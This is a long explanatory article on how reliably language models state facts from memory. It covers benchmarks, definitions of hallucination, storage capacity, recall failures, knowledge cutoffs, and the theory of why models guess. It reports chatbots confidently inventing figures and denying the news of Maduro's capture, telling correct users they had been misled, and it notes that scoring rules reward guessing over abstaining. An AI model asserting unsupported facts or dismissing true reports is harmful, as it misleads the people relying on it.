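# Factual claims that language models make from memory: how reliable they are and what rules restrict them

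## What it means for a model to answer from memory

Large language models are neural networks that continue text, and a growing share of the public asks them factual questions. When a model has no search tool or document to work from, its answer comes from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This is an answer from memory, which researchers call a "closed-book" answer. Many such answers are right, but some are wrong in ways the reader cannot see.

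*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hard factual questions, asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal. This value is the heat that a ton of the fuel gives off when it burns, and the answer must be in million British thermal units (Btu) per short ton, to one decimal place. Among the benchmark's example answers, "24.8" is correct, and "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as no attempt, which researchers call an abstention.

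The wrong answer is the best presented of the four, because it gives the one decimal place that the question asked for and is the only one to state the unit. But it is about 13 percent too high, while "25", which looks like a rough guess, is off by less than 1 percent. The answers 28.0 and 24.8 are worded with equal confidence, so a reader without a table of fuels can't tell which is right. Errors that don't involve numbers can be just as hard to spot. Another example in the grading instructions concerns the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The farm was in Faulkner County, but the wrong answer places it in Polk County, Arkansas, and nothing in the wording reveals the error.

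### How facts get into a model, and when they stop

Right and wrong answers look alike because the same process produces both. Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model predicts the word after "The capital of Australia is" better if its weights somehow encode the answer, so facts build up as a by-product of this training, without anyone entering them individually. Facts stored this way are called parametric knowledge, because weights are also known as parameters.

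Post-training, the second stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant, largely through example conversations and through scores for the model's own answers. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then put it through "substantial post-training".

When someone asks a question, the model again assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process can produce either "24.8" or "28.0". It doesn't look the number up in a table of fuels, and it doesn't attach a source.

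A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, which came out that June, and August 2023 for the older Claude Opus 3. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) uses two questions to show why the cutoff matters. The first is which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Any capable model can answer that from memory. The second is which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. That fact comes from one day's market report, which appeared after the models in the study had finished training, as far as the researchers know.

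The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents or web pages when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can take the fact from them. Retrieval does not change the model's weights.

Developers can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's conversation, and users often never see them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own instructions above those of a developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's above the user's. The system prompt in Jackson and colleagues' benchmark tells the model to give only the answer, and adds that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A model that answers 28.0 in this test therefore does so even though it was explicitly invited to abstain.

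The line between answering and abstaining is partly a matter of convention. In one of the grading examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample answer is a disclaimer of any knowledge, followed by the suggestion that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This answer is graded "not attempted", even though Ginet is correct.

Instead of asserting an answer flatly or abstaining, a model can state how uncertain it is. Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers to which it attaches 80 percent confidence are right. The confidence may be a figure or phrase in the answer, or a probability that researchers read from the model's internals. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' conduct,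 Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Calibration doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that gets 30 answers in 100 right, and attaches 30 percent confidence to each, is perfectly calibrated but of little use for looking up facts.

### Two senses of "hallucination"

An answer like 28.0 is commonly called a "hallucination", a word that can mean either output that the source text doesn't support or a statement that is false about the world. Some answers fit only one of these meanings. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, machine translation researchers first used the word for output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document didn't support, even if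 it was true. Later, when people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, they increasingly used it for fluent statements that are false about the world. One of the paper's examples is an answer that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factuality, which is agreement with the world, from hallucination, which is output inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in front of it. Suppose a model with a training cutoff of September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the most recent Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is false, since Paris hosted the Games in 2024, but by this definition it is not a hallucination, because the training data supports it. Now suppose the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars,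 and asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is true of the world but is a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. An answer can also be both false and a hallucination. In the paper's illustration, a model asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, praises its unique collections of novels.

The two cases need different remedies. Newer information would correct the Tokyo answer. No existing information would improve the Storyhouse answer, so the model should abstain there. Bang and colleagues point out more generally that abstention prevents hallucinations but, unlike retrieval, adds no knowledge.

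Their definition is harder to apply, though, because outsiders can rarely inspect what a company trained its model on. Bang and colleagues therefore draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models trained on, and ask about things that do not exist. Jackson and colleagues instead check answers against authoritative sources and call the wrong ones hallucinations, whatever the training data contained. By that standard, 28.0 is a hallucination. Nobody outside the developer can tell whether it is also one under Bang and colleagues' stricter definition, because a page in the training data may have given that figure.

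Liu and colleagues propose that every test state what counts as true, what the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. A response then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. They give a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who study summarization might count this as a hallucination, while those who study general question answering might not. The proposal makes such disagreements visible but doesn't settle them. It is also narrower than a test of whether claims are supported, because a claim that the chosen standard can't settle counts as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination. Usage remains divided. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the distinction between hallucination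 and factuality, while benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience still count plain factual errors as hallucinations.

### Why memory matters when search exists

Most chatbots can now search the web, but usage data suggests that they often answer without searching. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. ChatGPT searched in 42,273 of 690,754 turns, about 6 percent, and Claude in under 3 percent. These figures overstate the role of memory in factual answers, because many turns, such as a request to shorten an email, need no outside facts, and because the share of turns with a search has been rising. The paper also reports a more informative controlled comparison, in which four companies' models received the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for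 825. Whether a question is answered from memory therefore depends heavily on which product the user is using.

System prompts explain part of the gap. When the team gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. GPT-5.3-chat ran fewer than a third as many under the same instructions, so most of the difference seems to come from the models themselves.

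A model is also more likely to answer a question about recent events from memory if the wording does not show that they are recent. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested five commercial models on multiple-choice questions about news that had appeared after their cutoffs, so the models should have searched. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did so at least 90 percent of the time. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 questions, but answered 38 of those 39 correctly. When the question contained no year and no word such as "recent", the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast dropped from about 0.84 to just under 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards correct answers found by search and penalises most failures to search. The effect of time words is the study's more useful finding. Its results are a poor guide to which product is best, because they tested products from 2025, asked each question once and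 did not give every model the same instructions.

A model can still answer partly from memory when it runs a search. Amani and colleagues broke responses that involved a search into atomic claims, which are single statements that someone can check separately. They found that at least 15 to 20 percent of the claims had no support in any page that the search returned or the response cited. These claims probably came from the model's weights, and they scored lowest for factuality, at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for ChatGPT's claims that had a supporting citation right beside them. A language model assigned the scores, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

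Searching well also takes knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the benchmark, gives the example of MCP, which in questions about AI software stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model whose weights lack this fact may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve useless pages.

The pages that a search returns can also be wrong. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a search returned a wrong identifier although the model had the right one in memory, and the error carried through to the final result. It also describes a model with search tools that stopped at a plausible guess from memory without checking it. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search improves accuracy on questions that have an answer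 but makes models worse at declining to answer questions that have none.

### Why providers restrict claims, and where

An output restriction is any rule or mechanism that stops a model from stating certain claims, or from stating them precisely. Providers have three reasons for wanting such restrictions, and a user whose request is refused often cannot tell which reason applies.

One reason to stop a model from stating a claim from memory is that the claim is likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists incorrect medication dosages among the mistakes that a model can make while trying to do what the user wants. The coal coke figure is another example. This reason no longer applies once the model has good evidence. If it is given a reliable table of fuels, nobody has grounds to stop it from stating the value.

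A true claim may still be dangerous. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of detailed information about how to make a chemical weapon. A correct recipe does more harm than a garbled one, and neither better calibration nor a search tool would make the answer safer.

A claim may also expose the provider to legal risk. OpenAI lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals of its rules, and Askell and Carlsmith write of "liability harms", which fall on Anthropic because its own model took the harmful action. This risk depends on whom the claim concerns and which law applies. A statement that a named person embezzled money might be defamatory, unlike a wrong heating value, and a cautious company could decide to block all statements about that person, including true ones.

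The reasons for restricting claims overlap, since a false accusation is both an error and a legal risk, but success is measured differently for each. A restriction meant to prevent errors works if the remaining claims are more often right, and every correct claim it removes is a drawback, while a restriction meant to prevent danger removes true claims on purpose. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, which applies to every kind of restriction.

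Providers can act at several points. Post-training can make a model abstain more often on obscure figures, but this changes its behaviour for every user, and a developer cannot easily undo it for one product. Written instructions are quicker to change. The constitution allows businesses that build on Claude to have it decline certain questions, and a system prompt could forbid any figure without a source, though this works only as far as the model follows the rule. A filter outside the model does not depend on the model's compliance. It can act on the question, as with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, where safeguards against dangerous use flag many queries about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to less capable models. A filter can also act on the finished answer, by deleting a claim or making it less precise. For coal coke, "between 20 and 30 million Btu per short ton" is true but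 less useful than 24.8. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, to limit the damage when one of them fails.

The hard part of filtering out errors is choosing which claims to act on. The text of the answer helps the filter no more than it helps the reader, because 28.0 looks like any other number. The filter therefore needs a signal from a reference source or from some measure of the model's confidence.

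## How facts are stored, recalled and overtaken by events

A wrong answer such as 28.0 for the heating value of coal coke doesn't show why the model failed. The model may never have stored the value in its weights during training, or it may have stored the value but failed to recall it when asked. For facts that change more often, the model may also give an answer that was true when its training data ended but no longer is. A larger model or better training text helps with missing facts, helps less with facts the model has stored but can't recall, and doesn't help with facts that have changed since training.

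### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a fact that rules out more alternatives takes more bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies in which each birth date was chosen at random from 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), so each date takes about 16 bits. Because they had generated the biographies, they knew how much information the text contained and could use a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum it must have stored. They found about 2 bits per parameter across models of many sizes and several designs, so a birth date takes up the equivalent of about eight parameters.

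At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small today, could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. Real models of that size store far less, and the same experiments suggest why. The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when the training text stated each fact about 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it stated each fact 100 times. Adding junk text reduced storage much more. When seven eighths of the text was junk, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as it did without the junk. Marking the useful passages with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised this to half.

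Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training models on strings of random tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only retain them by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the amount retained rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra digits stored very little. The figure is at the upper end of the range for factual knowledge, because memorising a random string doesn't require a model to find a fact in a sentence and answer questions about it.

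Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues challenged the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to size in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026). They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts without error, and tuned the training more thoroughly than earlier teams had. The width the model needed (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. In the larger tests, doubling the number of facts increased the required width by about two.

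In this experiment, however, every entity had its own token, and each token needs its own row of weights. In the largest test, with 49,920 facts, those rows made up 99 percent of the model. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, capacity came to between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter in the six largest tests, close to the 2024 figure. The result therefore does not show that large models can hold vastly more than earlier work implied. Commercial models use a fixed vocabulary and build most names out of several tokens, which the experiment did not test. About 2 bits per parameter still seems the best working estimate for facts, although it comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

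*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) looked for the same limit in released models, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest questions. For some of the hardest, a model must name the research field of a computer scientist whose work has 10 to 50 citations, along with a paper, system, institution or co-author. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

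Among models of the same size, release date made almost no difference to factual accuracy. On reasoning tests, by contrast, recent small models match older ones many times their size. If factual knowledge had become more compact at the same pace, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference probably arises because a model can work out a sum it has never seen but can't work out the year in which a particular museum opened.

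Li's selection of questions accounts for some of the effect of model size, because it dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, about 15 percent of the candidates. But this filter doesn't obviously explain the flat trend over time, which is the more important result. Among commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5 percent, averaged over the tiers. In the most obscure tier, the leading models scored only about 22 to 28 percent, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

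### Why rare facts lose out

During training, a fact's average effect on the weights is proportional to how often it appears in the text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the consequence gradient dilution. Common facts produce large, consistent adjustments to the weights, while a rare fact produces a few scattered ones.

Training also gives a model little incentive to learn a rare fact. After the words "The museum opened in", a model does fairly well by spreading its probability over plausible years. Learning the exact year for one obscure museum would barely reduce its total error. When someone asks about that museum, the model therefore falls back on a plausible year.

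Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how much frequency and size each matter. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the references from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, which had about 1.2 million works in a large research index, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32.

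Their explanation starts from superposition, the finding that networks represent more concepts than they have independent dimensions, so the representations overlap. When a model retrieves one fact, it also picks up faint traces of others, which act as noise. It recalls the fact reliably only if the fact's own signal is stronger than this noise. Frequent mention in the training text strengthens the signal. The noise falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

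For 16 models of known size, the team fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two quantities account for about 60 percent of the variation in quality. Making the model ten times larger raises the sum in brackets by 1.48, while having ten times as many works on the topic raises it by only 0.46. A tenfold increase in model size therefore helps as much as having more than a thousand times as many works. One reason may be that additional works mostly introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones.

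Even the largest models do much worse on the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. The fitted curve implies that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Small models filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, for eight of its nine political science references, with a different year each time.

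The study covers only references, and it uses the number of published works as a stand-in for training data, which nobody outside the companies has seen. Its lead author also co-founded the service that checked the references. The other authors compared that service with human reviewers and found that it accepted no invented references as real, although it failed to recognize some real ones.

### Facts that a model holds but can't produce

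Li and Smith's team both scored final answers, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to recall it for that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a benchmark designed to distinguish the two cases. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. Each fact connects a subject, which the article names first, to an object, which it names later. For example, the band Oasis (the subject) played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (the object). A direct question asks for the object (where did Oasis first play?), and a reverse question asks for the subject (which famous band first played at the Boardwalk?).

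To test whether a model has stored a fact, the team recreates the conditions of training. The model receives the text of the article up to the point just before the answer, typically about 100 words. In one task it must continue the text. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence. The team collects eight responses to each task and calculates a grade:

g = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

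Partly correct answers and non-answers count as neither right nor wrong. The fact is "encoded" if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with thinking turned off. Thinking here means any intermediate text or computation before the final answer.

The test for "known" is stricter. The model now gets no article and has to answer four separate questions, two direct and two reverse. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses more natural language. The fact is known if g is above 0.5 on all four. The team runs this test with and without thinking, which gives five profiles.

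| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The last profile covers facts that the model may have deduced from other facts or guessed, and perhaps some that the encoding test missed.

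Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the benchmark and graded more than 4 million responses. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of them (the paper also gives this range as 26 to 34 percent). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11 to 12 percent.

In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85 percent of the facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Much of that gain did not lead to correct answers, because recall failures became more common, peaking at 40 percent when the models answered without thinking.

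Some of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks that include a hundred words of helpful context. It counts as known only if the model succeeds on all four questions asked without that context, so reliably answering three isn't enough. Someone who asks a single question will therefore see fewer failures than the headline figures suggest. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded. The context might also help a model guess, although the team excluded facts that looked guessable. These choices affect the size of the gap more than they affect comparisons between kinds of fact, because each kind is tested the same way.

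#### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts, which came from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, which came from the most-visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. So for this model, most of the disadvantage of rare facts lay in recall. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B had not encoded many of the rare facts.

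Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model that learned "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is, a pattern Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse". GPT-5 shows a mild form of it, recalling 74 percent of encoded facts on reverse questions, about 9 percentage points lower than on direct ones. One explanation is that training stores the link in only one direction.

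Calderon and colleagues tested that explanation by offering the right answer among four choices. If the reverse link were missing, reverse questions should have stayed harder, but they were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. This suggests that the models hold some association in both directions but have trouble producing a name when the question starts from the less familiar end of the link. Multiple choice is weaker evidence than free recall, because a model can also reach the answer by eliminating implausible options. Simple rewording, by contrast, made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical comparisons.

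#### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before they answer, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

This is surprising, because recalling where a band first played takes no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider it more likely that thinking helps a model locate facts it has stored than that it lets the model deduce them from other facts, because thinking rescued at most a fifth of the facts that had failed the encoding test. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistently correct, which suggests that it does more than vary the answers so that one of them is more likely to be right.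 A user who turns thinking off to save time or money loses this benefit, which covers 10 to 20 percent of the facts for the strongest models.

All the facts in the study come from Wikipedia, which seriously limits the claim that storage is nearly solved. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, and other websites copy and paraphrase it. Li's results include more obscure facts. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, thinking raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, partly because some models declined more questions. The benefit was largest for moderately hard questions and vanished in the most obscure tier, as one would expect if thinking mainly recovers stored facts and the most obscure ones were never stored. A model may likewise never have stored a figure from a specialised table, such as the heating value of coal coke.

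### When facts change after training

A model can store a fact well and recall it easily but still mislead users because the fact is out of date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that the European Union had set its limit at exactly that level in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge appears to end. The question did not refer to recent events, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that the date mattered.

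Checking a model's stated cutoff only partly protects against outdated answers. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model matches most closely. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's text each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model, was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best matched the 2019 versions, so someone relying on the documented date could get an answer based on an article four years older.

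Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. A new crawl of the web contains a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software that removes duplicates also misses copies that differ slightly, so many old versions of an article can remain alongside the latest one. Three models trained on a different collection, which included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, did match that month.

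Pęzik and colleagues measured models' knowledge cutoffs from their answers alone, so the method also works for commercial models. They asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the scores dropped. The results varied widely.

- Grok 4 stayed at around 1.7 until late 2024, in line with the November 2024 cutoff that its developer, xAI, had declared. When the researchers asked the model itself, it gave November 2023.
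- Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice. It averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The declared cutoff was January 2025.
- OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024. It put its own cutoff at September 2021.

A model's statement about its own cutoff is therefore poor evidence. The measured dates can also mislead, because the models were instructed not to speculate, so a drop in performance can reflect caution as well as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 percent of the questions in its first period and 47 percent in its second. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of the questions about events after its measured cutoff, so it attempted most of them with little relevant knowledge.

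Models are especially likely to have trouble recalling events from the last months before their cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years, in analyses, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. When a company collects its training data, an event from five years ago has built up that coverage, while one from the previous month has little beyond the first news reports. A model stores a fact less reliably when the training data mentions it less often, as in the experiments with 100 and 1,000 exposures. Grok 4's steady scores show that a developer can limit the effect, but a model may still fail to recall a late event that was in its training data.

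Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* makes a related distinction between a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", although the two dates coincide for that model. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its four current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so in early December 2026 even these models lacked about five months of news.

#### Why a model doesn't know the date

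A model can't determine from its weights how much time has passed since its training cutoff, and so how outdated its knowledge might be, because the weights stay the same whether someone uses the model a week or two years after release. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that, after post-training, models behave as if the current year were within about one year of their training cutoff. It also finds that post-training can update the year a model states, but that the same methods do not easily change the year implied by its language patterns, which come from pretraining.

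Providers therefore tell the model the date. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the Claude website and apps automatically include it in the system prompt at the start of every conversation. These prompts don't apply to Anthropic's API, so if a developer using the API leaves the date out, the model has to infer it from the conversation or assume a date from the period its training data covers.

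### Chatbots that deny the news

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The version that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that the chatbot also suggested what might have confused the user, for example sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers, also denied the event and attributed such claims to misinformation.

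In Wired's article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude too first replied that it had no information about an invasion or capture, and that this had not happened as of its cutoff in January 2025. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly.

Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson similarly said that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computation on it. CJR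 argues that failing to search on a plain question about current events is a defect in a product that advertises up-to-date answers.

That argument explains why the system had no current information, but not why it denied the event. Someone who hasn't seen the news can say so, and Claude's first sentence came close to this. ChatGPT instead treated the event's absence from its training data as evidence that it hadn't happened. That data repeatedly described Maduro as president and contained no report of his capture, so a denial was probably the more likely continuation. Such a denial does more harm than an ordinary error because it tells a correctly informed user that they have been misled.

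In the second case, Anthropic wrote a fact into Claude's instructions. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without this line the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its training cutoff and its knowledge that he had falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. On this account, the model treated a true statement about the 2024 election as the false claim about the 2020 one, which its training text had covered at length.

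The cutoff alone can't explain this. Anthropic lists a cutoff of August 2025 for Opus 4.6, seven months after the inauguration, so the training data should have included reports of it. If Willison is right about the denial, the model had probably learned the newer fact only weakly, and years of text about the 2020 dispute and the Biden presidency outweighed it. Anthropic may also have kept the line from an earlier model as a precaution. Anthropic removed the line with Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which Willison attributes to that model's reliable cutoff of January 2026. By then the training data covered about a year of Trump's second term, so the model could presumably answer correctly without the line.

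Anthropic has since used the same method for other news. The system prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about a suspension of access to some of the company's models, connected with US export controls. The notice tells Claude that these events happened after its training data ended and that it should confirm them when a user asks. Willison points out that this prevents incorrect answers. The notice also tells Claude to search for newer information when it can, since the notice may be out of date.

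## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

A model that never stored a fact, or can't recall it, often gives a plausible date, place or figure instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed a widely discussed theory of why this happens in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

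The theory has two parts. The first, which rests on a theorem, is that pretraining produces a model that fills gaps with plausible falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The second is an argument about incentives. The tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", which favours models that keep guessing. Other teams have since tested this argument by training models under different scoring rules. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, presents a revised version of the theory.

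### Why pretraining produces errors

The proof compares generating statements with the easier task of labelling plausible statements as valid or as errors, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the statements to be labelled come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are a random sample of plausible falsehoods.

Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the proof counts a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as rejected otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that every model then satisfies

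error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

- The error rate is the share of falsehoods in the text that the model generates.
- The misclassification rate is the share of statements in the Is-It-Valid test that the model labels wrongly.
- V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the 1/E cutoff and the share of the model's own output that does.

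The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates any falsehood it wrongly accepts with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much. When the model wrongly rejects valid statements, a calibrated model still puts as much probability below the cutoff as the training text does. The valid statements there can account for at most V/E of that probability, so the rest must fall on falsehoods.

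A person's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones, leaving out leap days. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects them all. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date lies above the cutoff, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, almost exactly how often a random guess is wrong. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid response would raise V/E only to 2/364.

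The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose a model gives too much probability overall to the statements above the cutoff. Scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text. Pretraining adjusts the model to make improvements of this kind, so it should end with δ near zero. This reasoning does not depend on the design of the network or on predicting one word at a time. Falsehoods in real training text would add further errors.

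### Facts that appear only once

To get a figure from the bound for a whole class of facts, one needs to know how many of them are missing from the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, estimates this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the statements in a large sample about birthdays concern people who appear only once, the method estimates that about 20 percent of further statements would concern people who have not appeared at all. The share of statements that appear exactly once is called the singleton rate.

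A calibrated model has to put about that much probability on birthdays it has never seen. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, nearly all of this probability falls on wrong dates. A singleton rate of 20 percent therefore implies an error rate of at least about 20 percent. The errors need not concern the people who appeared once, whose birthdays the model may have memorised. We can estimate from their number how many other people are missing from the training data.

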